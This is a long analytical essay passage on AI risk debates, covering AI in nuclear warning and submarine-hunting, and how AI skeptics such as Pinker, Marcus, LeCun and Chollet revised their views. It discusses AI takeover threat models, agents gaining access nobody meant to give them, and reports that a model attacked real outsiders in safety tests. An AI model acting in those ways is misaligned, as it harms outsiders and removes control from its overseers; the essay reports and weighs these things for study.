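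Ornstein and his colleagues relied partly on the claim that computers lack common sense, which is weaker now that language models have so much of it. But their point about time still holds. American warning systems had given false alarms because of a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator loaded by mistake. Each time, people had long enough to work out that something was wrong.

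False alarms are a problem even for very good systems, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10 million, about 99 percent of the system's alarms will be false. A sensible officer would look for other evidence before believing one. A policy of launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, leaves very little time to do so. Alan Borning (1987) asked whether such a policy could ever be responsible.

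In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that this system did not use machine learning, but worries that AI could make an officer in Petrov's position less willing to doubt the machine. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people who monitored instruments without an automated aid did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft after their operators trusted the system's identification.

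Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control, and a program that recognized a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argued that countries had avoided catastrophe by using conservative engineering and keeping software out of critical functions in nuclear command systems.

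### Finding hidden nuclear forces

AI might help a country plan an attack as well as warn of one. A country's second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could strike back. They are mainly missiles on submarines, which hide in the ocean, and on trucks, which keep moving. These forces deter an attack as long as no enemy can destroy them all at once. A country that could destroy all of a rival's forces would have something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and the rival might be tempted to fire first for fear of losing its weapons.

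Several analysts think AI is making this more likely. Herbert Lin, who wrote the 1985 article on missile defense, collected their views in a book review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025). Rose Gottemoeller, a former arms control negotiator, feared that sensors everywhere, combined with the analysis of huge amounts of data, could expose even mobile missiles and submarines. Paul Bracken expected machine learning to combine data from many kinds of sensor into a much better picture than any one could provide. James Johnson thought AI could make the hunt for mobile launchers "faster, cheaper, and more effective".

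Edward Geist had worried about this too. In the same 2015 essay in which he called superintelligence a practical impossibility, he warned that submarine-hunting drones could upset the strategic balance. Eight years later, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, he emphasized the advantages of the side that hides. He was arguing against the belief that computers will lift the fog of war, meaning commanders' uncertainty about what is happening around them. American officers had held this belief for decades. In 1996 the head of the Air Force predicted that it would soon be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

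Geist's first objection is that data may be false. A sensor may be faulty, or a report of troop movements may come from an enemy agent. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust. More data can help build that theory only if those data are trustworthy, which raises the same question.

Geist's second objection was that, in the worst case, the computation needed to identify targets grows faster than anyone can add computers. Suppose sensors report 40 objects, each either a missile launcher or a decoy. There are 2^40, or about a trillion, possible combinations. If each piece of evidence concerned only one object, a computer could classify the objects one by one. But a radio signal may have come from any of several objects, so a conclusion about one affects the others. Each new report can rule out some combinations, but it also has to fit with all the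 earlier reports. Geist had made the same kind of intractability argument against superintelligence.

Geist also argued that AI helps the hider more than the seeker. The country that owns the missiles knows how they work and can test its tricks against a simulated attacker, while the real attacker has to guess what it will face. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes the "fog-of-war machines" that Geist expected, which would use AI to fake images and radio signals, deceive radar and design physical objects that image-recognition programs misidentify. Past contests followed a similar pattern. When radar made bombers easy to see, air forces jammed it, dropped strips of metal foil to create false echoes and flew low.

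The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since following one submarine from the moment it leaves port takes far less computation than finding a whole fleet in hiding. Geist's later argument is a better guide to whether a disarming attack could succeed, because the attacker would have to find nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

### Are approximate answers good enough?

Lin admired the book but qualified its argument about computation in two ways. The proof of intractability covers the worst possible battlefield, and commanders may meet only easier ones. They may also accept an approximate answer, which often takes much less computation. Some methods guarantee a result that is, for instance, at least half as good as the best possible one, but the guarantee fails if the designers have made a wrong assumption about the problem.

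Both qualifications are sound for ordinary warfare, in which a commander who finds half of the enemy's tanks has done well. A disarming nuclear attack leaves much less room for failure. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it will sink all ten only 35 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, at least one submarine survives about one time in ten, and a single American submarine can carry about 90 warheads. The worst case also matters more here because the side hiding the submarines is trying to bring it about.

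Horowitz adds practical obstacles that have little to do with computation. An attacker would have to locate every mobile launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. In half an hour, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers, if the terrain allowed it. At sea, underwater drones small enough to deploy in large numbers have little power, and radio waves travel very poorly through water. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect some submarines on their way out, but watching the whole ocean would take an enormous number of sensors.

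Horowitz warns that this assessment depends on how fast the technology develops. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, to wait about 45 years for a program that could do mathematical research. It took less than ten. Programs that combine sensor data may also improve faster than expected. But better reasoning will not change how radio waves behave in seawater, and new batteries and sensors take years to test and manufacture.

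Geist argued that the world's complexity would limit the power of even an attacker with excellent AI. This is some reason to doubt that an AI system could disarm every nuclear power, but it doesn't apply to a system that used deception itself, because Geist expected AI to be very good at deception.

### Decoys and targeting in current wars

Recent wars support Geist's view that simple deception still works. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden Ukrainian decoys of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia later laid car tires on the wings of its bombers. An American military technology official said in 2024 that the tires made it hard for image-recognition programs to identify the bombers as aircraft.

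The tires did not protect the bombers from a better-planned attack on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 military aircraft and destroyed about ten, including nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost contact with their operators and used AI to continue along a planned route. The attack shows that nuclear forces can be vulnerable to cheap weapons, but it is weak evidence about submarines because the bombers were parked in the open at known bases.

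AI can also increase the number of mistakes by increasing the number of targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, but sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the system was only a database for comparing intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, people approved the strikes but had no time to catch most errors.

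### How hiding can cause false alarms

Uncertainty makes a disarming attack less likely to succeed, but it can also make an accidental war more likely. A false signal that conceals a submarine may confuse a system for detecting missile launches. Geist described deliberately creating situations that an enemy could reasonably interpret in several ways. An enemy will probably hesitate to attack if it cannot tell where a submarine is, but might either hesitate or fire if it cannot tell whether an attack has begun. Insight Turkey's reviewer saw this risk but noted that the book has no specific proposals for managing a crisis.

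Uncertainty about a rival's AI could be dangerous in the same way. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of a rival building superintelligent AI could lead to a preventive strike. Lonergan points out that governments have no reliable signs that a rival is close to building it. A government might therefore start a war over an ability its rival lacks and might never get.

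Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. If he is right, hiding weapons well makes automation less dangerous. A country that feels vulnerable has more reason to let machines respond quickly. The Soviet Union, for example, developed a system called Perimeter because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be similarly tempted to automate.

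The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. How much this helps depends on what those people know and how long they have to decide. Petrov had a few minutes and his own reason to doubt the computer's warning. The system had reported only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would have begun with far more.

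## How the skeptics have revised their positions

Many of the people who argued that the world is too complex for machines are still publishing, so readers can compare their old and new statements. Brooks scores his own forecasts every January, and Geist has gone from calling superintelligence a practical impossibility to arguing that AI will help armies hide. Some of the others have changed their positions much more, though a few have barely changed theirs.

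### Hofstadter's collapse of belief

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, changed his mind dramatically. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 18 years later and could only play chess. In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, the model answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter saw "a mind-boggling hollowness" in such answers.

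A year later he told an interviewer how it feels when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He now expected AI to overtake people soon and to become as incomprehensible to them "as we are to cockroaches". GPT-4 had surprised him partly because it passes signals in only one direction. His theory of the mind depended on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and he had not expected anything like thinking from a network without them.

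Hofstadter was already afraid of AI in 2014, though he thought what he feared was far off. His former student Melanie Mitchell described a meeting at Google that year where he said he was terrified that simple programs might match the creativity of people like Chopin. He also kept a low opinion of what the models wrote, and in the summer of 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

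Hofstadter gave up only the capability version of the argument, which held that machines would remain limited. He had not relied on the power version, so he had nothing left to reassure him.

AI researchers in general have become more worried too. The AAAI panel of 2009 wanted to tell the public about "the overall comfort of scientists". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The panel and the survey are not strictly comparable, because the panel was a small group of invited leaders and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer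 such a survey.

### Pinker's case in 2026

Steven Pinker has held the same view for more than a decade. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine but depend on a whole chain of events. In the 2018 book extract in Popular Science, he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to certain goals, and said it made no sense to ask when AI would exceed the human level. In a March 2023 comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from psychology, biology and real AI.

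In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that competitive debates reward clever put-downs over truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but still called most extinction scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips.

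The letter lists four arguments. The first, which Alexander quotes in full, comes down to this:

1. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly.
2. It can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
3. So intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing superintelligence.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that the case for AI being dangerous doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point one will surpass people. Progress will eventually level off, he wrote, but nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

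Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that language models failed at questions such as "I put two trophies on a table, then add another". Alexander expected larger models to get these right, and Pinker doubted it. The next generation answered them easily. In February 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Measured by METR's time horizons, it did improve exponentially. Even at the slower of METR's two estimates, a doubling every seven months, the horizons grew more than 80-fold between Pinker's remark and November 2026.

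Pinker's idea that intelligence is a set of separate gadgets has held up better than his forecasts, though Alexander has challenged it with evidence for a general factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training.

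Alexander compared models from different generations, which weakens the comparison. A newer model is trained with more data and computing power, so it would beat an older one at nearly everything even if the skills were unrelated. Abilities within one generation are still uneven, and OpenAI's agents had different success rates on different kinds of research work. Pinker can fairly say that "smarter than humans" is a vague description of such a system.

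But an AI system with uneven abilities that was better than its opponents at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning could still be dangerous without being all-knowing or good at folding laundry. The second step of Pinker's argument, about experiments, bears more directly on how powerful a system could become, though people have to wait for the same experiments.

### What are the odds worth?

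Pinker also distrusts the numbers people attach to these fears. In his November essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the dispute, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

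Pinker's 2015 point about a chain of events shows why probability estimates are so unstable. Suppose a takeover requires five steps. If each has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a takeover is about 3 percent. But a machine that has managed the first step could probably manage the rest. If the first step still has a 50 percent chance but each later step has a 90 percent chance, the chance of a takeover rises to about 33 percent. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these assumptions, so the calculation supports Pinker's complaint about precision but not a low estimate.

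The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is a good example. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the extinction threat from AI, quotes him as saying that 10 percent over the next 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and as putting the risk at more than 50 percent in April 2024. The second figure has no time limit, which may account for part of the difference.

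According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and should be regulated, but they disagree about how much its dependence on people protects against catastrophe. Pinker considers it a safeguard that people make the chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Like the need for human hands, this dependence offers much less protection against a machine that governs through people than against one that would have to run without them.

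Pinker had not changed his mind by the end of November, when he discussed the subject on a podcast. Shermer (2026) introduced the podcast in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* with much the same questions: whether intelligence brings a desire for power, what superintelligence means, and where the odds come from.

### Marcus from the pause letter to Anderson Cooper

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and drew more than 30,000 signatures.

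Marcus supported a pause even though he thought the technology had reached its limit. He explained at the time that the risk did not depend on superintelligence. In his view, a chatbot that makes things up and is available to millions of people is dangerous because it is unreliable, and criminals can use it before it is very clever. He and Davis had expressed much the same worry in *Rebooting AI*.

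Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) responded to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at these companies sincerely fear extinction. Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee, had put the chance of it at more than 10 percent within a decade. But Marcus saw little reason to think they understand how the world works outside their own field, and said they knew nothing about war.

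Marcus did not expect machines to try to take over any time soon, and he wrote that superintelligence was not here yet, "though presumably true eventually". Even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged, he argued, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to every human's death. He considered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt so far but found its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

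That remark matters more than the rest of the essay. In 2019, readers could take comfort in robots' trouble with doorknobs. By 2026, Marcus accepted that people would probably build capable machines, and he relied on the power version of the argument.

His demand for a detailed account is reasonable, and the RAND team's study of extinction scenarios comes closest to meeting it. But both concern only extinction, and a system could take lasting control without killing everyone.

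Marcus also argues that the warnings have backfired, because each prediction of doom brings the leading companies more investment and a decade of such talk has concentrated power in their hands. He lists the pause letter, which he signed himself, among the warners' publicity successes. In his essay on corporate motives, Alexander responds to a harsher charge, that companies invented the danger for profit. He points out that several of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This does not answer Marcus's complaint, because a sincere warning can still attract investors.

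### Mitchell, LeCun and Chollet

In a 2019 *New York Times* article, Melanie Mitchell, now at the Santa Fe Institute, doubted that a superintelligent machine could outwit everyone and yet lack the common sense to understand what people wanted from it. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and Yann LeCun argued against the claim that AI is an existential threat.

Mitchell's recent work is about how to tell what a machine has understood. In 2025 she and her colleagues asked AI models and people to solve puzzles made of colored grids and to state the rule behind each answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched human accuracy. But the models' rules relied more often than people's on accidental features of the grid, such as the numbers that stood for the colors, and less often captured the intended idea. Mitchell therefore accepts the scores but disputes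 what they measure. Her finding is a useful warning about how models may behave in unfamiliar conditions, but it is less useful as reassurance, because a system can still reach its goal by a shortcut.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has always expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he denies that language models will do it. In January 2022 he gave the example that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Everyone knows this, but he thought nobody had written it down, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly saying what would happen to the object.

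He also presented a mathematical argument in his 2023 lectures. A language model writes one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of making the answer go wrong, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 words would stay correct about 0.005 percent of the time. The formula is right if errors are independent and permanent. But reasoning models correct many of their own mistakes, and proof checkers catch others, which is how AI systems have produced correct proofs tens of thousands of lines long.

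Even so, LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that language models "basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He had just left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change, largely from video, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The slow progress of robot hands gives it some support, but the mathematics that language models did in 2026 shows that they can go much further than he expected.

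LeCun thinks AI can be kept safe by design. He wants machines that can act only to satisfy goals and limits that people have built in, and in 2019 he co-wrote an article arguing that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. His position is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener and faces the same objection, that a machine may satisfy its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. Another, practical difficulty is that the systems companies have put to work are language models, which LeCun described in his 2023 lectures as "not controllable".

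François Chollet changed his estimate more openly. In 2024 he complained that the success of language models had delayed progress toward general intelligence by drawing researchers away from other ideas. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the first of his ARC tests, and 87.5 percent with far more computing power. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. In 2025 he said his estimate of the time remaining until general intelligence had fallen from about ten years to about five.

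Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can any longer invent tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He introduces a harder test whenever machines solve the last one. Critics sometimes accuse him of moving the goalposts, but he stated his criterion in advance, and each new test is an attempt to find such tasks. AI took about five years to reach a high score on the first version of the test and about eight months on the third. A shorter timetable does not contradict his 2017 essay, which was mainly about how fast a machine could improve itself.

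### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most influential restatement of the skeptical case. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, whose far-reaching effects took decades, and argued that the obstacle lay in the people and institutions that have to adopt it. They did not argue that any particular task was beyond machines.

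In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then learn to use the products and reorganize their work around them. A breakthrough speeds up only the first of these stages. Factories bought electric motors long before they gained much from them, because the gains came when owners redesigned the whole building around the new source of power. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis-detection program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

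Some skeptics think slow adoption would protect people from a badly designed superintelligence. They expect that a system would have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones, and that a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled anything dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power. They argued that people are powerful mainly because of their tools, and that AI is another tool people can use. To gain power over people who have AI of their own, a machine would need to be far better than those people at tasks that matter. In some of these tasks, they argued, trained people are already close to the best achievable result, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. They picked two such tasks and made predictions about them that events could prove wrong.

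| Prediction in April 2025 | Results by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events | The best bots tied with a team of professionals on mixed questions | Still standing, but only just |
| AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | AI beat coached debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising small donations | Untested as worded, wrong about persuasion in general |

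The tie between bots and professional forecasters fits the skeptics' reasoning if it lasts. If chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, bots should catch up with the best people and then stop improving. If the bots are clearly ahead in 2027, trained people were not close to that limit. The professionals were far ahead a year before the tie, so the tie alone cannot show whether the bots have stopped improving.

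The prediction about persuasion still stands because it is worded to cover only persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly counts as that. But the reason behind the prediction now looks weaker, because training could not bring people up to the AI's speed.

The wider argument about slow adoption describes how a product spreads through an economy, but a system could gain power without spreading that way, and this gap matters more than either prediction. AI laboratories adopt their own systems first because they need no outside customer's approval. Agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal showed, so the gradual tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on do not cover every way a system could gain power.

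In November 2025 the two clarified the limits of their view in a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until a much stronger kind arrives, and that this stronger kind would not be normal if it were built and used in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and when the stronger kind will arrive.

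### What a careful skeptic can still claim

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, tried to define a position consistent with all this. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and the world will change radically very soon afterward.

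Williams doubts this, but he says a responsible skeptic does not deny what AI can already do, predict confidently that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. These conditions rule out Dreyfus's forecasts and the impossibility proof of Landgrebe and Smith, who restated their position in October 2026 with almost no change. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among the responsible skeptics, though Pinker's remarks of 2022 and 2023 would not have met the conditions.

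The skeptics' remaining arguments are about speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, its abilities may stay uneven, and society may take decades to absorb it. Williams starts from the general point that predictions of the largest and fastest change in history need very strong evidence. He also thinks that the skeptics' best arguments do not dispute the direction in which AI is heading, and that none of their arguments is conclusive, so governments have to plan for the possibility that the skeptics are wrong.

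Williams is cautious partly because of the record of past forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with an excellent record gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for the next five years that turned out to be surprisingly accurate. Williams also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because AI contributed to the work. That is some evidence against the claim that AI will improve itself only slowly, though it covers one company for about a year.

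Slower change would still be valuable, because it would give people time to notice and correct problems. But that prospect is much less reassuring than what skeptics argued before 2020, from which a reader could conclude that there was nothing to prepare for.

### Learning or moving the goalposts

People should change their reasons when the evidence changes, but it is suspicious when someone loses a reason and stays just as confident. Suppose a skeptic is 80 percent sure that machines will never become highly capable, and 50 percent sure that they could not take power even if they did. That skeptic should be 90 percent sure that people are safe (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). Once it is clear that machines will become highly capable, the figure should drop to 50 percent. A skeptic who stays at 90 percent either was relying all along on the claim that machines could not take power, or has failed to learn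 from losing the other claim.

Hofstadter and Chollet revised their positions openly, saying what had surprised them and changing their estimates. Pinker can say that his main reason for doubting the danger was never that machines would be incapable, since he had distinguished intelligence from ambition as early as 2015. That defends his conclusion, but he also used the machines' failures as evidence, and he has been slow to concede that those failures disappeared. Marcus worried about unreliable AI before doing so was popular and still does, so much of his position needed no revision. He now accepts that superintelligence will probably come, which is a real change and makes the question of whether people could resist it more urgent than his tone suggests.

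Those who warned of danger deserve the same scrutiny. They were mostly right about capability, but that does not confirm their forecasts of what AI will do to people. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for the most advanced AI, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. In the ending that Pinker attacks, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. By November 2025 Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said that progress had been somewhat slower than it described and that "around 2030" was a better guess. He gave a date and revised it publicly, which is also what one would want from a skeptic.

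Other warnings are harder to check. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This wide range reflects their uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens before the 2040s could count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who warn of extinction have no standard argument that a critic could test. The three run a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the matter. One reader answered that it is unreasonable to accept only direct observation as evidence, and it is true that nobody could observe extinction first and study it later.

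Older warnings about AI often described a machine that misunderstands its instructions. Bostrom, for example, imagined one that was told to make people smile and did it by paralyzing their faces. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that people who had used such examples should become less worried, because GPT-4 could explain why nobody would want their face paralyzed. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human wishes, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

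MIRI's reply is fair to some of the older texts, which say that a machine might know what its makers meant and ignore it. But many readers took the examples to be about misunderstanding, and if that problem was supposed to be difficult, it is good news that it has partly gone away. The behavior of AI agents in 2026 gives some support to the remaining claim, that a machine may understand people and still act against them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked real outsiders in its tests, often said when asked separately that such attacks would be harmful.
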